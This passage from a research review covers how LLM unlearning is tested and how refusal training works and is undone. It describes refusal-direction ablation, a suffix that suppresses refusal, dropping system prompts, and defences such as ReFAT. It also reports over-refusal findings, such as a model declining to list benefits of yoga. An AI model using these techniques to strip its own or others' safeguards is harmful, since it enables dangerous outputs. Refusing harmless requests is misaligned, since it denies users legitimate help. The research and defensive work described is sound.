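3. Split them at random into a set T and a set V.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T and test it on V.

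Training on T should undo any general suppression of such facts, but it can't teach the model the facts in V, because T contains no information about them. If accuracy on V returns, the facts were still in the weights.

They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The facts came from 20th-century history, from MMLU and from a version of WMDP without near-duplicates, which kept only 785 of 3,260 questions. They unlearned from plain text and retrained on multiple-choice questions. Their measure of success is

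recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V after retraining / accuracy of the original model on V after the same retraining

The recovery rate, which is the model's score after the attack divided by its score before unlearning, was at least 88% for every method on all three datasets. This slightly overstates how much knowledge the attack recovered, because both scores include correct guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, and the share recovered above chance would be (61.6 − 25) / (70 − 25), or about 81%, which is still most of the knowledge. Making RMU so strong that it ruined the model's general ability didn't help prevent recovery either.

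Results differed on a fourth dataset, for which Deeb and Roger made up names and birth years and taught them to the model by fine-tuning before applying unlearning. Recovery stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. Since the original model can't score above 100%, those two unlearned models must have scored below 35% after retraining. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after training on T. The two methods therefore left almost nothing recoverable, so the test can evidently detect removal when it occurs.

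This result comes from a corrected version of the paper. In the first version, some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the facts. Roger explains in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), a forum post about the paper, that a reviewer's question led to the discovery of the mistake. The paper suggests that fine-tuned facts may be easier to remove because fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, as Jain and colleagues had found. If this is right, benchmarks like TOFU make unlearning look better than it is, since their facts also come from fine-tuning.

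The design addresses the objection about added information in principle and largely in practice. The 31.2% control shows that training on other birthdays adds little beyond guessing. The real facts have no such control, because it would require a model that had never seen them, and the TOFU result shows that facts can share unintended patterns. But a shared pattern would have to be very informative to explain scores so close to the original model's. The design doesn't address the objection about formats, because both retraining and testing use multiple-choice questions.

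The retraining test can also miss hidden knowledge. If an unlearning method hid every fact in a different part of the model, training on some of the facts might not restore the others. Deeb and Roger tried a moderately difficult case, in which they taught a model birthdays through the first half of its layers and unlearned some of them through the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

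One commenter under Roger's post thought the test might be too strict, because perfectly removing everything about Harry Potter could leave a gap of exactly the right shape for a little training to fill in again. Roger answered that if a little training can restore the knowledge, an attacker can restore it too.

### Probes and patching

Other researchers look for the knowledge inside the model instead of trying to get the model to output it again. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, train a probe at each layer to write out a full answer from the activations, whereas Li and colleagues' linear probes only picked one of four options. They train each probe on part of the material the model was meant to forget and test it on the rest. The new probes recovered substantial content on TOFU, WMDP and a benchmark of news and books, including from RMU models that had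 passed linear probing. In one example, a model treated with NPO gave the wrong year in answer to a question, but a probe three layers earlier produced the right one.

This suggests that the activations of unlearned models hold more information than linear probes had detected. But a probe that can write text can also learn a lot from its training examples, and the patterns that Feng and colleagues found in TOFU would help it on the held-out part. The results would be more convincing if they were compared with results from a model that had never learned the material.

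Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) build that comparison into their score in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. Activation patching means copying activations from one model into another and observing what changes. They use a full model that knows the facts, a "retain" model trained without them, and the unlearned model. At each layer, they copy the retain model's activations into the full model and measure the drop, d₁, in the log-probability of the correct answer. They repeat this with the unlearned model's activations to get d₂. If d₂ is as large as d₁, the unlearned model's activations at that layer are as uninformative about the fact as the retain model's. If d₂ is zero, the knowledge is intact.

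The score averages d₂/d₁, limited to between 0 and 1, over the layers where d₁ exceeds 0.05, with more weight for layers where d₁ is large. Suppose that d₁ is 2 at one layer and 1 at another, and that d₂ is 0.5 and 1. The ratios are 0.25 and 1, so the score is

(2 × 0.25 + 1 × 1) / (2 + 1) = 0.5

or half erased. Lee and colleagues compared 20 measures on 150 models that they had unlearned with eight methods. Theirs was the best at distinguishing models that had seen the facts from models that hadn't, and the most stable when they compressed or retrained the models.

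The comparison used TOFU, where it is easy to train a model without the facts. Doing the same for hazardous biology would require repeating pretraining. The score also measures what is in the activations, which RMU shows can differ from what is in the weights. RMU's noise would probably make the full model fail as well, so the score would count the layers after the noise as erased even if their weights still held the knowledge.

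*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compares how much 12 unlearning methods change a model internally, by measuring how strongly its loss on a given text responds to each weight. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU shifted this sensitivity by 7.1% for hazardous text, 6.0% for related harmless text and 0.2% for unrelated text. Three other methods shifted it by less than 1% for all three kinds of text. Methods with similar forgetting scores often differed this much in how far they shifted sensitivity, and the same method behaved differently from model to model. A large shift doesn't prove that knowledge was removed, but these differences are a good reason not to assume that a result for one model holds for another.

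### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filter dangerous text out of the pretraining data instead of trying to remove the knowledge after training. Their filter first looks for terms from a blocklist. The stricter version discards every document with two or more of these terms, which was 8.4% of the main pretraining data. In the milder version, a small classifier reviews flagged documents during the last stage of training and lets harmless ones through. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch and found no loss of ability outside biology.

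Researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps.

These models also serve as the control that most relearning tests lack. If fine-tuning on unrelated text taught a model to answer WMDP questions, it would raise the scores of filtered models too. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on Wikipedia text, and their scores didn't change. The same training quickly undid circuit breakers, a defence related to RMU. The comparison isn't exact, because the models and texts differ from those in the unlearning studies. Still, it is the best available evidence that knowledge that returns after a little unrelated training was still in the weights.

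Filtering can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to help write 1,000 questions from scientific abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. This limitation matters for any model that can search the web. Adding circuit breakers blocked this use of the prompt, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

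Filtering also seems to do little against harmful tendencies, such as writing abusive text or complying with dangerous requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from few documents, whereas a model can be abusive without any specific knowledge.

They admit that 10,000 steps isn't very many. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run many more, and finding good training text may be harder. WMDP and its datasets, for example, cost over $200,000 to make. Larger models may also be able to work out missing facts from what remains, as Roger warns in his post, and experiments on small models can't show in advance whether they will. Developers who have already trained a model on unfiltered data would have to retrain it from scratch to use the method.

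## Refusal training: one direction that controls refusal

Developers train a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or by preference optimisation, which makes the better of two answers to a request more probable. Unlike unlearning, refusal training is meant to leave the model's knowledge in place, so finding that knowledge doesn't show that the training failed. Refusal training should be judged by how difficult it is to stop the model from refusing.

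By early 2024, researchers knew that refusal training was easy to undo. Arditi and colleagues recount that several groups had done so by fine-tuning chat models on malicious examples, with minimal loss of other abilities, and that others had found that even harmless training data can weaken it. Nobody could yet explain how a chat model gets from a harmful request to a refusal, though earlier work had found directions that separate harmful from harmless requests. Adding one of these directions to the activations of Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, had raised refusals of harmless requests by 8 percentage points.

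### From a circuit to a direction

Arditi and his co-authors first described their study in an April 2024 forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, and published the paper in June. They had set out to find a refusal circuit, the neurons and attention heads that together produce a refusal. They used the usual method, changing the activations of individual components and measuring the effect on the output, but it gave them only a rough outline of a circuit and little insight into refusal.

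They then tried a simpler hypothesis, that many kinds of harmful requests produce the same feature somewhere in the middle of the model, and that this feature puts the model into what they call a "should refuse" mode. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

The researchers looked for the feature by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, and erased it by directional ablation. In the forum post, they chose the best direction only by how well erasing it stopped refusals. This selection didn't favour directions that also cause refusals, so the prediction that the chosen direction would cause them was a real test. In the paper, they used both effects to choose the direction.

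### What the ablation did

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, with and without the ablation, and gave every answer two scores. The refusal score depends on whether the answer contains stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful text.

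The safety score matters because an answer without a stock refusal phrase can still be harmless or nonsensical. Phrase matching also seems to work badly on altered models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) cites an agreement of 0.37 between phrase matching and human labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Language models fine-tuned as judges reached about 0.81. ("Abliteration" is the popular name for removing the refusal direction.)

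The models normally refused nearly all the harmful requests, but with the direction ablated they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests that they normally answer. The paper used 100 harmless requests for this test, and the earlier post used 128. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga might be dangerous.

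Arditi and colleagues also tested some of the models on 159 requests from HarmBench, another benchmark. The table gives the percentage of requests that the model failed to refuse, as judged by HarmBench's classifier. A system prompt is text that the developer puts before the conversation to instruct the model.

| Model | Unaltered | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
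| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The Llama 2 system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, and Arditi and colleagues suspect that the altered model still follows this instruction. If they are right, the ablation removes the trained habit of refusing but leaves the ability to decline when told to. Someone who has the weights can get around this by leaving out the system prompt.

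Removing the direction barely changed general abilities. In the largest model of each family, it moved the MMLU score by at most 1.4 points and the score on a set of school mathematics problems by at most 1.5. Only the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Its questions cover subjects like conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what models learn to refuse. These small effects are good evidence that removing the direction acts on refusal in particular and doesn't just damage the model.

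Arditi and colleagues also studied how a prompt can get past refusal training. They took one nonsense string that makes Qwen 1.8B comply and appended it to 128 harmful requests. The activations then contained hardly more of the refusal direction than those of harmless requests, whereas random strings of the same length left the direction strong. The attention heads that contribute most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the nonsense string. One string and one small model are limited evidence, but the result suggests that a prompt can suppress the refusal direction roughly as ablation does.

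### Whether the direction stands for harm or for refusal

The researchers used the name "refusal direction" for convenience, and wrote in the forum post that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or something that people can't interpret. They also didn't know how the model computes it from the text of a request, or how later layers turn it into a refusal.

A difference in means can't show what the direction represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages includes both whatever marks a request as harmful and whatever makes the model refuse.

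*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) distinguishes a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless request as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of the request. A model may also refuse a request that it judges harmless. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, the harmfulness direction comes from the request itself and the refusal direction comes from the fixed template text that follows it. Arditi and colleagues also took their direction from the template text, so "refusal direction" is probably the right name for it.

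If harm and refusal are separate, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse) could work by suppressing either. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied 26 types of jailbreak and found that the effective ones lowered the harmfulness signal in most models, although a larger drop didn't reliably mean more success. They validated their harmfulness direction by showing that adding it causes refusals, so it may be partly a refusal direction. *Minionese* describes the opposite pattern in the work on separate directions, where a model can still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak makes it comply. Both can be true, since *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress either the harmfulness or the refusal direction, depending on the class of attack.

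### Whether there is only one direction

"A single direction" can mean that one direction is enough to control refusal or that only one direction controls it. Arditi and colleagues tested only the first claim, and they describe their paper as an existence proof. The forum post went further and described plots of the activations as strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional, because harmful and harmless requests separated along only one main axis.

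In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found more directions that control refusal, using training instead of averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until ablating it stopped refusals of harmful requests without changing answers to harmless ones, and adding it caused refusals of harmless requests. The resulting directions had fewer side effects than a difference in means, with a 40% smaller drop in TruthfulQA score on average.

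They then searched for whole sets of such directions in the shape of a cone. A cone built on two perpendicular vectors b₁ and b₂ contains every direction

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂

in which λ₁ and λ₂ are zero or positive, but not both zero. If b₁ points east and b₂ points north, the cone covers everything from east to north. In all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions that control refusal. The more dimensions a cone had, the more of its directions worked poorly, especially in smaller models.

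Perpendicular directions may still belong to one mechanism, because later layers can mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also became weaker in later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if ablating either one left the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions nearly met this condition and still controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four of them together stopped more refusals than ablating the difference-in-means direction.

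This rules out the idea that only one direction controls refusal, but it doesn't show how many the model normally uses. A search like this could find a vector that disrupts refusal without being part of how the model refuses. To address this, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for strings of text that suppress one of the independent directions, and the strings got past refusal 36% of the time. So text can suppress that direction, though they had selected the strings to do this. They had also trained all the directions on the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding other mechanisms.

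Ablating one direction can stop refusal even if several directions control it, as long as refusal needs all of them. In the same way, a lamp wired to two switches in series goes out when either is off.

Other results, however, suggest that models have backup mechanisms for refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked for sets of features whose removal makes a model comply. They found the features with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features in these sets weren't active on the original request, yet leaving them out of the ablation cut the number of requests the model complied with from about 600 to 372 of 861 in Llama-3.1-8B, and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma-2-2B. Prakash and colleagues conclude that dormant features switch on when others are ablated. A short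 forum study of the same Llama model, *Refusal Is Redundantly Distributed, Not Localized*, ablated a separate direction at each layer and found that skipping layer 12 didn't change the result. But ablating the layer 12 direction at every layer was also enough by itself, so redundancy across layers doesn't protect a model when a single direction is ablated at all of them.

### Other refusals and other models

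Chat models also decline questions that leave out necessary details or ask for something the model can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts covering these cases and harmful requests. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for more information.

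When Joad and colleagues ablated the direction for safety refusals, those refusals fell sharply, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of prompts in categories unrelated to safety. Arditi and colleagues had studied only harmful requests, so their result holds for safety refusals but not for everything a model declines.

The finding that one direction controls refusal doesn't hold equally for every model. A 2026 forum post, *Single Direction vs Low Rank Refusal in Small LLMs*, tested it on seven models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Ablating the best single direction produced compliance scores of about 80% to 96% in four of them, but only 39% in Phi-3-mini, 21% in Llama-3.2-1B and 15% in Llama-3.2-3B. The post suggests that refusal in the resistant models occupies several directions, which it calls a low-rank subspace.

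The evidence for this explanation is thin. On a larger set of 500 prompts, ablating three directions raised compliance in the 1B model from 25% to 37%, but ablating five raised it only to 30%. In the 3B model, compliance was 37% with five directions ablated, up from 26% with one. Both models therefore still refused most prompts after several directions were removed. The post's method may have missed the right direction because it used only the last token of the prompt. Arditi and colleagues searched several positions and found that others worked better for some models. Joad and colleagues also got their best ablation of Llama-3-8B from an earlier position.

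Training could also explain why models differ. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse: imitating example answers, imitating answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and preference optimisation. In all three models, plain imitation and preference optimisation produced refusal directions more similar to each other than to the one produced by training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, training with reasoning also made the separation between harmful and harmless requests grow gradually across the layers, while with the other methods it peaked in the middle layers.

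These differences affect behaviour. On a set of jailbreak prompts, Gemma gave harmful answers 31% of the time after plain imitation, 8% after training with reasoning and never after preference optimisation. But the preference-optimised version refused 32% of a set of harmless prompts designed to look suspicious, while the version trained with reasoning refused under 1%.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the internal differences to the training objective and not just the data, but the amount of data also differed. Preference optimisation used 11,179 prompts and the other methods used 20,000. Their results show that refusal can work differently after different training. But because their main experiments add or subtract directions instead of ablating them, they don't show whether ablating a single direction would stop refusal in each case.

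### Training a model to refuse without the direction

Knowing the direction also helps defenders. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta and their collaborators, first extended Arditi and colleagues' experiment with the nonsense string. The researchers applied four kinds of jailbreak to three models, and all four moved the activations away from the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks largely failed.

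This suggested that a model able to refuse without the direction would also resist jailbreaks. Their method, ReFAT, trains the model to refuse harmful requests while ablating the direction, so that the model has to recognise harm in some other way. It keeps recomputing the direction during training. It also avoids setting the component to zero, which had noticeably harmed performance in early tests. Instead it uses m, the average component on harmless requests:

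x′ = x − (x·r)r + m r

In the two-dimensional example used earlier to explain ablation, r was (0.6, 0.8) and the harmless average had a component of 1.4. The request at (5, 5) now moves to

(0.8, −0.6) + 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.64, 0.52)

Its component along r is 1.4, the same as a harmless request's, but the model must still learn to refuse it.

ReFAT made the three models more robust to a wide range of jailbreaks and needed much less computation than earlier methods that train against simulated attacks. It also helps against ablation itself. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a fall in ablation's success rate from 53% to 10% on Llama-3-8B.

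*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) changes the form of the refusal instead. Ordinary refusals are short and similar, which makes them easy to isolate inside the model. This defence trains the model on longer answers that give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then briefly explain why. After ablation, versions of Llama-2-7B and two small Qwen models trained this way still refused 91% to 97% of harmful requests. The ablation also lowered the MMLU scores of two of the three models by about five points, so the direction it removed probably no longer encoded only refusal.

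Hiding the direction has worked less well. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) edits the weights to replace the refusal signal with random substitutes that later layers can still read. This raised the refusal score after ablation by only 2.2 points on Llama-3-8B. The gain on Gemma-2-9B was 14.7 points, but the rate of harmful outputs stayed about the same, so the extra refusals may not have made the model any safer. *HARC* instead trains the harmfulness and refusal directions to go together. It reports a better balance of robustness, ability and willingness to answer harmless requests than six other methods.

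How good these defences look depends on how hard the attacker tries. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a test that kept the best of 96 ablations. The best ablation succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against other defences based on fine-tuning, and 99% of the time against no defence. The developers of each defence have also chosen their own attacks. *INSEP* (2026), a newer defence against removal of the direction, lists these attacks side by side. Several directions can control refusal, so a model that withstands the removal of one may still be vulnerable to an attacker who searches for another. Blocking ablation alone also doesn't stop anyone from fine-tuning the refusals away.

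### Explained for refusal training, narrowed for the single direction

The chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied refused nearly every plainly harmful request, which is what developers most directly claim for refusal training. Their result explains this behaviour and does not refute the claim. It also helps to explain why refusal training gives so little protection once a model's weights are public. Researchers already knew of this weakness from fine-tuning, but removing the refusal direction is cheaper. It requires no training and no examples of harmful answers, and altering a model with 70 billion parameters took less than $5 of computing.

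Later work narrowed the claim in the study's title. In most of the chat models tested, removing one direction is enough to stop most safety refusals. But other directions can also control refusal, the ablation is less effective in some small models, and it only partly stops refusals made for reasons other than safety.

Some base models already refuse, so the forum post was also wrong to assume that refusal develops only during fine-tuning. The post had used that assumption to help explain why the search for a circuit had found so little.

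## Where refusal comes from: base models that already refuse

A base model has only learned to predict the next token of its training text, much of it from the web, so you wouldn't expect it to refuse requests. In a footnote to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi and his co-authors therefore assumed that refusal was "a behavior developed exclusively during fine-tuning". They based their explanation for the failed circuit search on this assumption and on research suggesting that fine-tuning refines existing circuits rather than building new ones.

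Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested the assumption five months later in another short forum study, *Base LLMs refuse too* (September 2024). Neel Nanda supervised both projects.

### Three base models and their chat versions

Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench to the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, whose chat version is Vicuna. They counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, as Arditi and colleagues had done, and read answers themselves as a check. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't just refusing every request.

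The 48% depends on how the researchers presented the requests. A base model continues a text, so it needs a prompt that looks like the start of a conversation. Qwen's base model worked with the template of its chat version. Gemma's mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense until the researchers adjusted the template, partly by calling the speaker who replies "assistant" instead of "model". All three base models were therefore continuing a text in which an assistant was about to reply, and one commenter remarked that a base model would probably write a "henchman" with fewer scruples. Kissane and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact rates.

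Kissane and colleagues weren't the first to find that base models refuse. On the day of publication they added a note crediting Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, whose results included refusals by the base versions of Llama 2 7B and the first Gemma 7B. Kissane and colleagues now regard their main contributions as the experiments that move directions between models and the comparison of models from before and after ChatGPT. Qi and colleagues also showed that base models gave far fewer harmful answers when supplied with the opening words of a refusal, which considerably narrowed the gap between base and chat models. So a base model can continue a refusal once it has begun, and much of what safety training does is make the model begin one.

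### Moving the direction into the base model

A base model and its chat version could both refuse requests but use different mechanisms. To test this, Kissane and colleagues computed a refusal direction in each chat model and each base model, using 32 pairs of requests. They then applied both directions to the base model.

Adding either direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests, and many harmless ones too. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating either direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals. The ablation is more informative, because an added vector can push a model into behaviour it would never show by itself. If removing the chat model's direction stops the base model's own refusals, the base model must already have been using something along that direction. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training had strengthened an existing mechanism in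 these two models, which agrees with what Jain and colleagues had found in toy models.

LLaMA 1 7B was an exception. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests. Adding a refusal direction from either the base model or Vicuna, its fine-tuned version, made it refuse more, but ablating either direction left its refusal rate about the same. In Vicuna, ablating Vicuna's own direction reduced refusals, though ablating the base model's did not.

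Vicuna also refused with long, moralising explanations, while the base model's refusals were short and blunt. Adding the base model's own direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model claims it doesn't understand the request or can't help. They suggest that refusal in this base model may not depend on a single direction, or that finding the right one would take different data.

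### The dispute over the training data

The study included LLaMA 1 because Meta collected the model's web text before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 are newer, and their training data could contain text written by ChatGPT, including its refusals, so these two base models might have learned to refuse by imitating a chat model.

Commenters under the post thought the problem went beyond accidental leakage. One doubted that these were "pure" base models and suspected that they had undergone some safety training before release. Another pointed to the technical reports. Qwen2's developers had used earlier Qwen models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, and had mixed in examples of instructions with answers. Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. The evidence for Qwen is indirect, since the study used Qwen 1.5 and not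 Qwen2, but the Qwen2 report says that earlier Qwen models also had instruction data mixed into their pretraining.

One reply argued that the models still counted as "base models" because they had learned by predicting the next word. The critic answered that the dispute was over whether those words came from the internet. The critic was right, because the surprising claim was that ordinary web text teaches a model to refuse. Kissane and colleagues added the point to their limitations.

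The first sceptic had suggested testing Pythia, a family of models with public training data. One of the researchers tried Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a dataset released in 2020. It refused 13% of the harmful requests, and the sceptic replied that this changed their mind somewhat. With Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful, detailed and polite assistant and doesn't mention refusing, Pythia refused all the harmful requests. But many of these were again incompetent refusals, and the comment doesn't include a refusal rate for harmless requests under the same prompt, so Pythia may have been declining everything.

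One commenter proposed filtering as the main explanation, then withdrew the comment after considering LLaMA 1, whose refusals seemed to come from something in its ordinary training data. The commenter still found it plausible that filtering and ChatGPT text explain much of why newer base models refuse more eloquently.

One of the researchers later guessed that base models learn to refuse from internet text, where people very often write that they are sorry, can't help and don't know how to do something. This would explain the refusals that plead incompetence, and later work makes it more plausible that they are related to refusals on safety grounds. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models use overlapping mechanisms to decline for lack of knowledge and for safety. The two kinds of refusal share a direction,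 and features in later layers determine which kind the model gives. A base model that has learned to plead ignorance may therefore already have part of what safety training needs. Nobody has shown that refusals in LLaMA 1 or Pythia actually arose this way.

Gemma 2 also shows a hint of ChatGPT's influence. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a 2025 forum post, describes replacing the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model one after another with those of the chat version. When asked who had trained them, the early mixtures answered "ChatGPT by OpenAI". The pretraining data evidently linked chatbots with ChatGPT, but the model could have learned this link from either ChatGPT's own answers or news articles about ChatGPT.

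Since then, some developers have deliberately put refusals into pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tests pretraining with regular safety reflections. Before any fine-tuning, this cut the success rate of attacks on the base model from 9.9% to 2.9%, or to 1.0% in a second variant. Base models like these have already had safety training, so researchers can't use their refusals to determine what models learn from ordinary web text.

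### How common refusal is in base models

Later measurements confirm that many base models refuse harmful requests, but at very different rates. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports refusal rates of 97.5% for a Qwen base model, 47.5% for a LLaMA model and 29.5% for Ministral on 200 harmful requests, and suggests safety data in pretraining as a possible reason. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of requests and reports 48% for Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B.

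The clearest exception is OLMo-2 1B. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) compared the model's published checkpoints on 60 harmful requests. The base version rarely refused, and ablating a difference in means hardly affected it. After supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of chat training, the model refused nearly all the requests and had a working refusal direction. For this model, the footnote's assumption is close to correct. Size alone can't explain the exception, because the Qwen model in Kissane and colleagues' study is only half as large.

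Even a base model that doesn't refuse may have learned to recognise harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that OLMo-3 7B forms its representations of right and wrong during pretraining and keeps them through later training, but that its refusals depend only on the narrow part of them concerned with harm. This suggests that pretraining teaches the model to judge what is harmful, and chat training connects that judgement to refusal. However, the main experiment covered only one model, and a less direct check on Llama gave a different result.

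### Moving the direction the other way

If chat training only strengthened an existing mechanism, a direction from the base model should also work in the chat model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this reverse test in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, including on two of the model pairs Kissane and colleagues had used. They ablated a direction on harmful requests and added it on harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of requests the chat model refused.

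| Chat model | Requests | No change | Chat direction | Base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful | 98 | 1 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Harmful | 98 | 0 | 87 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Harmless | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Harmful | 85 | 4 | 13 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Harmless | 3 | 68 | 27 |

In Llama and Gemma, the base model's refusal direction had little effect. In Qwen, it cut refusals from 85% to 13%, most of the effect of the chat model's direction, though Du and colleagues describe this result as a failure too. They conclude that chat training changes the refusal direction. The method can work between models, because a direction for whether a statement is true, found in the base model, steered the chat model about as well as the chat model's own.

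Two explanations can reconcile the results with those of Kissane and colleagues. The first is that the two models' directions capture different things. A chat model refuses nearly all harmful requests, so its difference in means includes a strong refusal signal. The Llama-3.1-8B base model refused only 21%, so its average for harmful requests comes mostly from requests that it went on to answer. The resulting direction may reflect the subject of those requests more than refusal. The second is that chat training may have added ways to refuse that the base model lacks. The reverse test can't distinguish these explanations.

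Du and colleagues found that ablating the base direction in the Llama-3.1-8B base model lowered its refusal rate only from 21% to 17%. Meta released this model in 2024, well after ChatGPT appeared, yet it kept most of its refusals. The age of LLaMA 1's data therefore probably doesn't fully explain why LLaMA 1 didn't fit the pattern.

Comparing individual features hasn't settled how much chat training adds. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) used crosscoders, which are networks that describe the activations of two models with one shared list of features. An existing version of the method had labelled thousands of features as unique to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, but most of them were also in the base model. With an improved version, Minder and colleagues found features that did seem specific to the chat model, including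 separate ones for requests for harmful instructions and for stereotypes. But they can't tell whether chat training created such a feature or changed when an existing one becomes active.

Yu, Huang and colleagues looked for refusal circuits in base models. They kept the weights fixed and trained an on-off switch for each MLP neuron to find a small set that would produce refusals by itself and whose removal would make the model comply. In all three base models, they found such sets containing less than 1% of the neurons, and both effects held on new requests. Switching off the same number of random neurons had much less effect.

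The search rewarded these two outcomes, so it may have assembled a circuit that the model doesn't normally use. Separate searches on the same checkpoint found circuits that overlapped by only 26% on average. This redundancy might be a better explanation than the footnote's for why Arditi and colleagues found only a rough outline of a circuit. When Yu, Huang and colleagues followed Llama-3-8B through safety training, the overlap between the circuits of successive checkpoints fell from 98% to 78%. Chat training therefore seems to change the mechanism as well as strengthen it.

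### What the footnote's assumption cost

The assumption is false as a general claim. None of Arditi and colleagues' experiments depended on it, so their results for chat models still hold. However, their explanation for the failed circuit search is weaker, and so is part of their argument about risk. The same post defended publishing the ablation method partly because base models without safety training were already public, which is less reassuring if those models also refuse many harmful requests.

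Running the same 100 requests through the base models would have exposed the mistake. Researchers doing a quick study test its main claim but tend to take the background from the field's existing beliefs. In this case, the next quick study corrected the mistake. That study also relied on an untested assumption, that base models learn only from text found on the web, which a comment corrected after publication.

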